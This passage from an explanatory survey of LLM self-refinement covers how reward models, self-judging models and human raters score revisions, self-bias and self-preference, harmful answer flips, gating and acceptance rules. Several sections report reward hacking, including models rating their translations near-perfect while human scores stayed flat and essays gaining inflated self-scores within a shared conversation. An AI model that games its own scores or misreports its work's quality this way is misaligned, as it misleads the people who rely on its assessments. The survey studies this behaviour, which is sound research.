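| External reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Both internal scorers, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The internal scorers also agreed much more often after consistency training, and answers they both favoured were more often the correct choice on the benchmark. The external reward model produced a smaller gain in writing quality, even though it was a much stronger judge at the start. Zhou and colleagues suggest this was because it had been trained on different kinds of answers from those Mistral-7B was writing.

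It is less clear how much of the gain came from consistency, because the new method also used several judging prompts, swapped the order of the answers, and penalised length. When the researchers removed the consistency penalty from the third round only, the model still reached 22.7%, up from 18.5% after the second round. But the first two rounds had already used the penalty, so this test can't measure its full effect.

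Consistency training also doesn't show which scorer was right. It can spread a correct preference from one scorer to the other, or spread a shared bias. GPT-4 picked the winners in the final test, so the gain shows that the answers moved toward GPT-4's preferences.

### Reward scores across successive revisions

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) give an early example of reward models scoring a chain of revisions. They started with a model trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model criticised its answer according to a written principle, then revised it. It repeated this four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.

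Three reward models trained on human judgments then scored every version. The harmlessness score and the combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness rose with each revision, but the helpfulness score fell.

Both reward models could be right despite the opposite trends. A refusal to help someone break into a wifi network is less harmful and also less helpful to that person. Whether a reward model scores a revision above the original can depend entirely on which quality it measures. If a model edits the bridge paragraph for clarity and a reward model scores it for liveliness, a lower score doesn't show that the edit failed.

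The steady rise in harmlessness scores may also exaggerate the benefit of later revisions. When the researchers read examples, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harmful content, while further improvements were less obvious. They warn that reward scores become less reliable at high values, where the later revisions fall.

The scores also don't show that the model's criticisms caused the improvement. Large models scored similarly on harmlessness when they revised without writing a criticism first. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals.

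Constitutional AI uses both revisions and pairwise choices, but at different stages. The researchers first trained a new model on the revised answers. They then had a model choose the less harmful of two answers that the new model had written, and used those choices, together with human judgments of helpfulness, to train a reward model that guided the final stage of training. Each choice was between two separate answers, so the process never tested whether a model preferred its revision to its draft.

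The more recent data-analysis and rice-farming studies described earlier also found the largest gains in early revisions. But they used general-purpose language models as graders, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from reward models trained on human choices.

### When approval rises and outside ratings don't

A model can also rate its own revisions more highly when an outsider can detect no improvement. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pride and Prejudice*, using models that are now old. Each model translated sentences into English, listed the errors in its translation, and used the list to revise it. It scored each version from 0 (perfect) down to −25, deducting 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score.

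One graduate student scored 50 examples per model after ten rounds of translation from Yoruba, using the same scale and a reference translation for comparison.

| Model | Own score, start | Own score, round 10 | Human score, start | Human score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.6 | −0.0 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.9 | −0.7 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

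All three models came to rate their translations as nearly perfect, while the human scores barely changed or fell slightly. In one example, GPT-4 replaced "he added" with "he clarified" and then "he elaborated". It raised its own score for the translation from −11 to 0, although the translation still reversed the central fact about diabetic mice.

Xu and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores and the true quality *self-bias*. It grows partly because the model keeps a revision only when its score rises, so the recorded score can never fall. If eleven versions are equally good and the model's scores vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 6.3 points above the true value, close to GPT-4's increase of 6.4. A standard deviation of 4 points is plausible, since a single major error lowers the score by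 5.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Three open models wrote up to 32 separate translations of each sentence and chose the one they scored highest. For Llama 2 7B, the average overestimate rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. Choosing the highest of many unreliable scores therefore leads a model to overrate its own text even without revision.

But selection doesn't explain why the human scores stayed flat. If the models' scores had tracked accuracy even moderately well, choosing higher-scoring versions would have improved the translations. The revisions did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. The models may have given higher scores for those improvements while missing errors of meaning. The same models did improve their translations when a feedback system with access to the reference translation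 pointed out the errors.

### The effect of a shared conversation

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar gap in essays, although their setup had no rule that accepted only higher-scoring versions. *Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model acted as author and judge, with separate instructions. The author revised each essay using the judge's written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. People wrote the original essays, so the models revised their own text only from the second round onward.

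Three human annotators rated each version using the same rubric. None of them saw more than one essay from the same chain, so they couldn't reward a version for being the latest.

GPT-3.5 and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Human scores kept rising along with GPT-3.5's only for grammar and punctuation. For the development of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's voice, they stalled after one revision or later declined. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human ratings of its later essays rose too.

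The researchers also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore didn't come from a fixed preference for the revised essays.

The gap was clearest when the author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, although 23 essays are too few to rule out a smaller one. This is a strong reason to collect verdicts in a fresh conversation. A model that approves of a revision during the loop may be responding to its own feedback, which the revision was written to satisfy.

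A long shared history can't be the only cause of inflated approval. In the translation experiment, the models saw only the latest version and its feedback, and their scores still rose. Other possible explanations are the acceptance rule and the models' difficulty in spotting translation errors.

### Why self-preference partly cancels

Self-bias is easy to confuse with *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing beyond what quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to prefer their own news summaries to those written by people and other models. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better strengthened this preference.

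A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations by treating a judge's score as the sum of a text's quality, *Q*, and the judge's bias toward it, *b*. Applied to a draft and its revision, their formula becomes

$$P(\text{revision} \succ \text{draft}) = \sigma\big(Q_{\text{rev}} - Q_{\text{draft}} + b_{\text{rev}} - b_{\text{draft}}\big)$$

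If the model favours all its own writing equally, the two bias terms cancel when it compares its revision with its draft. Suppose the texts are equally good and the bias adds 1 point to the score of the model's own text. The model would choose its own text over another model's 73% of the time, but its revision over its draft 50% of the time.

The bias doesn't fully cancel if the revision is more typical of the model's writing than the draft, and the study of revised explanations by Tao and colleagues suggests that revision may have this effect. With a bias of 1 for the revision and 0.7 for the draft, the model would choose the revision 57% of the time. The difference in bias could be much larger if a person wrote the draft, as with the college essays.

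The formula also shows that a constant self-preference can't explain the translation results. GPT-4 began by scoring its translations about 8 points above the human rating and ended about 15 points above it. GPT-4 wrote both versions, so an equal bias toward each would have left the gap unchanged.

Chen and colleagues estimated self-preference separately from answer quality by comparing each judge's choices with the combined verdict of a panel of three other models. The panel was an imperfect standard, matching human choices on 74 of 100 test pairs. When Qwen2.5 models of different sizes compared their own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest model chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the panel chose them. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2.1 points.

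Style explains part of the remaining bias. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same attractive style, the self-preference of base Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A draft and a revision by the same model usually share a style, which is another reason to expect less self-preference between them.

### Labels that say who wrote the text

More recent models may show little self-preference when they don't know who wrote a text. In August 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Each model selected 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and all ten models scored the selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no new text, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style.

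Seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average. The researchers excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. When they also accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, the difference fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Labels had a much clearer effect. Describing a selection as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with written research proposals, the same change of label raised the overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

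Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect in pairwise comparisons. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring the other summary when the researchers swapped the labels.

A prompt that attributes both the draft and the revision to the judge should affect their scores about equally. A prompt that labels them "the user's draft" and "your revision" could bias the judge towards the revision, even if it wrote both. But the word "revision" may also lower the revision's score, as it did in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, so the net effect is hard to predict.

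### Reward models have stylistic preferences too

A separately trained reward model doesn't favour a text for being its own, but it can still favour a style. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, October 2026) showed this with a Mandarin phrase that means "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as the people in a comparison sample. In more than half of 307 examples from the models, the contrast was correct but unnecessary, often because nobody had suggested X.

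The researchers changed "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" and had five reward models score both versions of the full answer. In English, this would be like changing "the bridge closed not because of traffic, but because of cracks" to "the bridge closed because of cracks, not because of traffic". The table covers pairs in which a separate model had given both versions the same score on every relevant aspect of general quality.

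| Reward model | Prefers "not X, but Y" | Prefers "Y, not X" | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 | 10 | 11 |
| Skywork | 30 | 11 | 26 |
| OffsetBias | 38 | 14 | 5 |
| ArmoRM | 24 | 20 | 13 |
| InternLM2 | 16 | 28 | 23 |

Three reward models clearly favoured the common phrasing, one had no clear preference, and InternLM2 somewhat favoured the other phrasing. If a model revised its text from one phrasing to the other, whether the edit counted as an improvement could depend on which reward model scored it.

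FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias also favoured the original order where nothing in the context called for the phrase, choosing it in 68% to 77% of those comparisons, excluding ties. Two prompted judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, slightly preferred to keep the phrase in such cases too. Claude described one sentence as logically a little odd but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately.

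The writing model may have learned the same habit. Peng and colleagues found that the phrase became more frequent at all seven training steps they examined in five families of open models. These comparisons don't show which training data caused the increase. But if a writing model and a reward model learned from similar preferences, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the calculation for independent scorers suggests.

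Training against a reward model can exaggerate such preferences. Bai and colleagues found that overtrained models added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. The reward model had been trained on AI judgments about harm, and the writing model had learned phrases that scored well regardless of the question.

### What each combination suggests

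A reward score is most useful alongside the model's verdict and the direction of its edits. In the table, edits lean toward the revision when the model changes the draft's wording to the revision's more often than the reverse.

| Edits lean toward | Own verdict | Reward model favours | What this suggests | Test that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Revision | Revision | A real improvement or a shared bias | Match length and style, then ask human readers |
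| Revision | Revision | Draft | Inflated self-approval, different criteria or a reward model error | Hide all labels and score each criterion separately |
| Revision | Draft | Revision | Writing habits that the reward model shares, or an unreliable verdict | Repeat the verdict and try a reward model with different training data |
| Revision | Draft | Draft | The model tends to make this text worse | Allow it to leave the text unchanged |
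| Revision | No stable choice | Either | A small improvement or a stylistic preference | Use several reward models and human readers |
| Neither | Revision | Revision | The model recognises the better text but doesn't reliably write it | Show it both texts and ask it to continue from one |

The implicit reward can help explain the third row if the tester has the necessary probabilities. If it is higher for the revision, preference training probably encouraged the edit, even though the model now picks the draft when asked. If it is higher for the draft, the edit more likely came from the revision prompt or from wording the model already tended to produce before that training. Neither result shows which paragraph a reader would find better.

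## Is a revision that the model approves of more likely to be correct?

A model can revise and judge by the same mistaken standard. Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a driver who travels 60 kilometres at 40 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. The draft gives the correct answer, 48 km/h, because the driver covers 120 kilometres in two and a half hours. When asked to improve the draft, the model averages the two speeds and changes the answer to 50 km/h. If it applies the same rule when judging, it will also prefer 50 in a fresh conversation, whichever answer comes first, and the revision will count as a success in the agreement rate even though it introduced an error.

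A model's approval is evidence of correctness only if the model approves right revisions more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If half of all revisions are correct, and the model approves 80% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones, an approved revision has a 57% chance of being correct. A model that approves 95% of both has a much higher agreement rate, but a revision it approves has only a 50% chance of being correct.

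### Recoveries and harmful flips

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied how revision affects correctness by testing 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions with known answers: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (whether correlations support a causal claim). Each model answered a question, then reconsidered its answer without any new information.

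Zhang calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one a *harmful flip*. A change from a wrong answer to a right one is a *recovery*. The harm rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong, and the recovery rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that turn right.

If a model starts with accuracy *a* on *N* questions, it has (1 − *a*)*N* wrong answers and recovers a share *r* of them. It also has *aN* right answers and loses a share *h* of those. Subtracting the losses from the recoveries and dividing by *N* gives

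$$\text{accuracy change} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 230 of 1,319 problems correctly, or 17.4%. It recovered 35.0% of its wrong answers and lost 19.1% of its right ones:

$$0.8256 \times 0.3499 - 0.1744 \times 0.1913 \approx 0.2555$$

Accuracy rose by about 25.5 percentage points, even though revision ruined almost a fifth of the right answers. An invented model with the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 90% would lose 13.7 points:

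$$0.10 \times 0.350 - 0.90 \times 0.191 \approx -0.137$$

Revision helps only if the ratio of the recovery rate to the harm rate, *r*/*h*, is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the initial accuracy. Tang and Lin (2026) derive this threshold from the same accounting in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*. At 90% initial accuracy, the recovery rate must be more than nine times the harm rate. A model that corrects 35% of its wrong answers would have to spoil fewer than 3.9% of its right ones.

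Some of Zhang's other results show the same effect:

| Model and questions | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |

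The two Llama models have the same recovery rate and the larger one has a much lower harm rate, yet revision lowers only the larger one's accuracy. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set. Zhang tried five wordings of the revision request with 11 models on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least.

The 17.4% starting point is suspiciously low. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), the same Llama model started at 88% on GSM8K problems and fell to 69% when told only to revise. It lost 26% of its right answers and recovered about 31% of its wrong ones. Those rates are fairly close to Zhang's, but they produced a large loss instead of a large gain because the model started with far more right answers to lose. Zhang's prompt or answer format probably caused many of the initial failures,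 so some of the recoveries may have fixed the format rather than the arithmetic.

### Does the model pick the right answer?

Few studies record both whether a model chooses its draft or its revision and which of the two is correct. The most direct, *SCREWS* (Shridhar, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2023), is now old. In that study, ChatGPT answered questions, revised the answers it judged wrong, and chose between the two versions, presented in random order. It also chose between two answers it had produced independently by different methods.

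The researchers give the accuracy of the first answers (*K*), the second answers (*R*) and the chosen answers (*S*), along with the accuracy of a perfect chooser (*U*). Both answers are right in a share *K* + *R* − *U* of cases, and exactly one is right in a share 2*U* − *K* − *R*. When exactly one is right, ChatGPT therefore picks it at the rate

$$\frac{S - (K + R - U)}{2U - K - R}$$

| Pair of answers | First | Second | Chosen | Perfect choice | Picks the right one | Always taking the second |
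|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision, arithmetic | 71.9% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 71% | 71% |
| Draft and revision, questions about code | 73.5% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 91.2% | 89% | 67% |
| Two independent answers, arithmetic | 71.6% | 71.9% | 74.9% | 85.4% | 62% | 50% |

On arithmetic revisions, ChatGPT's choices were no more accurate than always taking the revision. They were more accurate on code, but the 89% comes from eight correct choices in nine pairs (95% interval 57% to 98%). The sample of independent answers is larger, at about 360 pairs, and its interval is 56% to 66%. ChatGPT's preference gave some information about correctness, but it still picked the wrong answer in more than a third of those pairs.

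Choosing between the draft and the revision helped more when revision made answers worse. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, revision lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 79.0% in one setup. ChatGPT's choices brought accuracy back to 85.3%, so the model rejected many of its bad revisions but did no better than if it had kept every draft.

More recent work confirms that a model's comparisons can identify correct answers. *V1* (2026) had models choose among several solutions they had written in parallel. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a method that combined solutions and compared them in pairs reached 93.3% accuracy, while scoring each solution separately improved results more slowly. These results are indirect evidence about self-revision, because parallel solutions differ more from one another than a draft and a light revision do.

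A model's approval is least reliable when the model firmly believes something false. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own wrong answer to a correct alternative. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the more capable judges likewise lost the most accuracy on questions they had answered incorrectly.

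A model could produce these results without favouring its own text. A strong model makes few careless errors, so when it gets a question wrong, it is often confidently mistaken, and it then judges the answer using the same mistaken belief. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to separating the two explanations. On questions about medical images, models favoured their own answers over other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when their own answers were wrong. A general preference for their own writing can't explain that difference.

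All three studies compared a model's answer with someone else's. In self-revision, the model wrote both answers, so a mistaken belief can lead it to prefer either one. If the draft was correct by chance, as in the speed example, the belief leads the model to prefer the revision that makes the answer wrong.

### Deciding beforehand or comparing afterwards

A system can decide whether to revise from the draft alone, or it can write the revision and then compare the two. Deciding beforehand saves compute by avoiding unnecessary revisions, but comparing afterwards takes the actual changes into account.

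Zhang tested only the decision whether to revise, made before any revision was written. The gate that made this decision was a small statistical model trained on questions with known answers. It used signals such as the language model's confidence in its draft and whether the draft followed the required format, but not which version the language model preferred.

| Model and questions | Keep every draft | Revise every draft | Use the gate |
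|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate helped Qwen2.5-7B by blocking many harmful flips while allowing enough recoveries to beat the drafts. For Llama, nearly all the improvement came from revising, and the gate added 0.6 points. In the last two rows, the gate blocked revisions that would have helped, and for Qwen3-Coder it eliminated the entire gain of almost 28 points. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every gate was tested on questions outside its training data.

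Knowing that a draft is probably wrong isn't enough to decide whether to revise it, because the revision may be wrong too. In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a gate to predict the effect of the revision. Llama 3.1 8B answered general-knowledge questions from memory and could then revise each answer using five retrieved passages. In one case, it changed its correct answer for Henry VIII's second wife, Anne Boleyn, to Anne of Cleves, although a retrieved passage confirmed the draft.

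Across 25,870 test questions, revision corrected 9% to 13% of all answers, depending on the retrieval method, and changed about 3% from right to wrong. Using the gate scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than revising every answer. The gate let through about 95% of the corrections, but also 38% to 46% of the changes from right to wrong. A gate trained to predict only whether the draft was correct did slightly worse on average.

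The model also wrote a fresh answer from the passages without seeing its draft. Choosing between the draft and this fresh answer was about two points more accurate than choosing between the draft and the revision. Adding the revision as a third option did not significantly improve accuracy. Llama's fresh answers were less accurate than its revisions overall, so they must have been right more often where the drafts were wrong.

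### Correcting an answer or solving the problem again

A revision may be right because the model found an error, or because it redid the problem from scratch and happened to succeed. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, distinguished between these explanations in cases where one model revises another's draft. The second model answered each question once with the real draft, once with no draft, and once with a placeholder that had the right format but no useful content.

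On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini's drafts were right 33.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash reached 87.4% when it revised them, 89.9% with no draft and 90.4% with the placeholder. The gain from revision therefore has three parts:

$$\underbrace{87.4 - 33.3}_{\text{total } 54.1} = \underbrace{(89.9 - 33.3)}_{\text{solving again } 56.6} + \underbrace{(90.4 - 89.9)}_{\text{review format } 0.5} + \underbrace{(87.4 - 90.4)}_{\text{draft's content } -3.0}$$

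Solving the questions again accounts for the whole improvement. On programming tasks, however, an empty program template raised accuracy by 26 to 43 points over solving directly, while a weak model's real draft was worse than the template. When the researchers reversed the roles, the stronger model's drafts usually helped the weaker one.

In self-revision, the same model writes both answers. If the revision is only a fresh attempt, recoveries (wrong to right) and harmful flips (right to wrong) should be equally common, because both have probability *p*(1 − *p*) on a question that the model answers correctly with probability *p*. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fits this pattern in Zhang's GSM8K test, with 27 recoveries and 31 harmful flips. Llama-3.1-8B does not, with 381 recoveries and 44 harmful flips, so the second prompt must have changed how well it answered. The model may have found errors, or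 the second prompt may only have led it to format its answers better.

### When the judge can't see the requirements

A judge may also approve a wrong revision because it lacks the information to recognise the error. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using feedback from a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the information given to the judge. The tasks came from IFEval, GSM8K and HaluEval, a set of factual questions. A program or answer key scored the results.

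| Feedback | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the necessary material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Errors confirmed by the program or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The judge without the material saw neither the instructions on IFEval nor the problem on GSM8K. On HaluEval it saw the question but not the supporting facts. Its feedback led to lower accuracy on all three tasks, although the loss on GSM8K could be due to chance.

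Most of the damage on IFEval came from changes to text that already met the requirements. Feedback from the uninformed judge fixed 90 violations and created 331, while the bare instruction to revise fixed 98 and created 56. On a subset of 300 texts, the share of requirements met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With an informed judge, it rose to about 93% over three rounds.

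Hiding the detailed requirements but still showing the user's general request lowered the share by 8 points in one round. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, uninformed feedback again lowered all three scores, while informed feedback raised them by 6 to 16 points.

The judge was never the model that revised the text, so the experiment doesn't measure self-approval. But a pairwise verdict has the same weakness, because if the prompt for the verdict leaves out a word limit or a source document, the model may approve a revision that exceeds the limit or contradicts the source, errors it would have noticed with that information.

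### What has changed since 2023

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), an influential early paper, found that when models such as GPT-3.5 reconsidered their answers without outside help, they were more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on several kinds of problem. In SAT logic puzzles, a solver assigns true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. The second column covers multiple-choice reasoning questions, whose answers are generally harder to check.

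| Model | Logic puzzles, before and after | Multiple choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% |

The contrast is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which corrected about three quarters of its wrong answers on the logic puzzles and spoiled none of its right ones. On the multiple-choice questions, it changed wrong answers to right ones on 12.75% of all questions and right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. Two independent attempts would produce a similar balance. Whether revision helps seems to depend more on how easily a model can check an answer than on a general ability to revise.

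Many newer models also reconsider their answers before they finish responding. In *First Try Matters* (2025), most of this reconsideration repeated the first answer, and it raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. In *AhaPro* (2026), a more recent model, Qwen 3.8 Max, gained 8.4 points on Chinese picture puzzles. It corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones.

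Open-ended tasks remain harder. *RefineBench* (2025) scored answers to 1,000 problems against checklists and found that most models improved little over five rounds of unguided revision. They improved much more when told what was missing. Reasoning models kept fixing the aspects they had already addressed, as we would expect if they used the same standard for writing and judging. A model that doesn't think to mention the detour in the bridge paragraph is unlikely to notice that it's missing when comparing two versions.

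Training can make models better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained to verify their own solutions became much better at recognising errors, including errors in another model's solutions. Models trained only to produce solutions improved little as verifiers, and some got worse. The training used problems with known answers, an outside standard that a model doesn't have when it revises its own prose.

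## How should refinement pipelines handle a mismatch?

The simplest remedy is an *acceptance step*. After each revision, a judge compares it with the draft, and the pipeline keeps the revision only if the judge prefers it. The basic Self-Refine loop has no such step, so it keeps revisions even when the model would prefer the draft.

An approval step helps only if the judge accepts better revisions more often than worse ones. Suppose 60% of revisions are better, and the judge accepts 80% of the better ones and 30% of the worse ones. Out of 100 revisions, it accepts 48 better ones and 12 worse ones, so 80% of the accepted revisions are better.

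If the judge accepted improvements and mistakes equally often, improvements would still make up 60% of the accepted revisions. The step would also slow the loop down. Keeping all 100 revisions gives 60 improvements and 40 mistakes, a net gain of 20, while accepting revisions by coin toss keeps an average of 30 improvements and 20 mistakes, a net gain of 10.

Even a good judge can do more harm than good if nearly every revision is an improvement. In the first example, the judge blocks 28 mistakes and 12 improvements. If 95% of revisions were improvements, the same judge would block 3.5 mistakes and 19 improvements. The first revision of a careless draft may therefore not need an acceptance step, unless mistakes are much more harmful than improvements are helpful.

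Checking matters more for later revisions, but the judge is less able to tell which of them are better. In *Refine-n-Judge*, repeated verdicts were close to chance by the end of each chain. Suppose half of the late revisions are improvements, and the judge accepts 55% of those and 45% of the rest. Then only 55% of the accepted revisions are improvements, compared with 50% if every revision were accepted.

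### Stricter verdicts

A developer can make the acceptance step stricter by asking for more verdicts. The table uses the rates from the first example and assumes the judge's errors are independent. Net gain is accepted improvements minus accepted mistakes, per 100 revisions.

| Rule | Verdicts per revision | Better revisions accepted | Worse revisions accepted | Accepted revisions that are better | Net gain |
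|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20 |
| One verdict | 1 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 36 |
| Win in both orders | 2 | 64% | 9% | 91% | 35 |
| Win two of three | 3 | 90% | 22% | 86% | 45 |

Requiring a revision to win in both presentation orders makes each accepted revision less likely to make the text worse, but it also blocks more than a third of the improvements. This rule has a greater advantage over the others when the judge has a position bias, because three verdicts in the same order would repeat that bias.

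A stricter pipeline requires the revision to win by a margin. Suppose the judge compares the two texts ten times, five in each order, and the revision needs at least eight wins. If the judge always picks whichever text comes first, the revision wins five times and fails. If the judge has no preference, the revision passes 5% of the time. The pass rate rises to 38% if the judge picks the revision in 70% of comparisons, and to 93% if it does so in 90%. The margin therefore blocks most small improvements as well as ties.

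Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, tested margins in a loop where the small model Qwen3-4B repeatedly rewrote a prompt for six kinds of maths problem. A program scored the answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about a model's own verdicts. Starting from a prompt that was already good, the loop without a margin accepted 120 edits over ten runs, and 54 of them did not improve performance on a separate test. In seven of the ten runs, the average score fell by more than two percentage points at some stage.

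Requiring a gain of at least one standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference, prevented all of these drops. The loop accepted a third as many edits but improved almost as much overall, by 3.4 points instead of 3.7. Requiring two standard errors cut the overall gain to 1.3 points.

### Comparing with more than the last version

Comparing each revision with the previous version limits the damage from any one revision, but small losses can still add up. Suppose a loop scores clarity, accuracy and liveliness separately, and accepts a revision that raises the average even if one of the three drops by up to 5 points out of 100. Ten accepted revisions can then take 50 points off the accuracy of the bridge paragraph.

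Comparing each revision with the original draft as well would cap the total loss at about 5 points plus measurement error. Hamm and Zhang prove this for any method of producing revisions. They also prove a stronger version, in which the loop records the best level reached on each quality and rejects any revision that falls far below it.

In the simulations, improving one kind of task often hurt another. When the loop compared each version only with the last one, some task fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 20% to 58% of runs. When it compared each version with the original or best scores instead, this happened in under 1% of runs. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, such a loss occurred in 13 of 30 runs without a check on each task, and in none of 30 with a check against either the original or the best scores. It also didn't occur in any of the 15 runs that compared each version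 with the last one, but those runs accepted only about four edits each, too few for small losses to add up.

All 13 losses had disappeared by the final prompt. They still matter if the prompt is in use during refinement, because users get the bad versions, but they matter much less for a paragraph that nobody reads until the loop has finished.

The stronger checks also reduced the gain in the average score. The average rose by 44 points when the loop kept every edit that improved it, by 37 when no task's score could fall far below its starting score, and by 34 when no task's score could fall far below its best score.

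A loop based on pairwise verdicts can also ask the model to compare each revision with the original draft. This catches cycles in which the model prefers each revision to the one before it but prefers the original draft to the final revision. Comparing each revision with the best version so far is harder, because pairwise verdicts don't establish which version is best. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) compares each new candidate with the current best text and replaces that text if the candidate wins. One mistaken verdict can therefore replace a better text with a worse one, and the loop won't compare the better text with later candidates unless the developer stores it and brings it back.

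### When to stop

The loop in *Refine-n-Judge* stops at the first rejection. With the rates from the first example, the judge rejects 40% of revisions, so such a loop runs for 2.5 rounds and accepts 1.5 revisions on average. In 30% of cases, the rejected revision that ends the loop is actually an improvement.

Waiting for two rejections in a row, as *Autoreason* does, makes the loop more patient. If the judge rejects each revision with probability *q*, then

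$$\text{average number of rounds} = \frac{1+q}{q^2}$$

At *q* = 0.4, the loop lasts 8.75 rounds and accepts 5.25 revisions on average. The calculation assumes constant rates, but in practice revisions tend to help less as the text improves.

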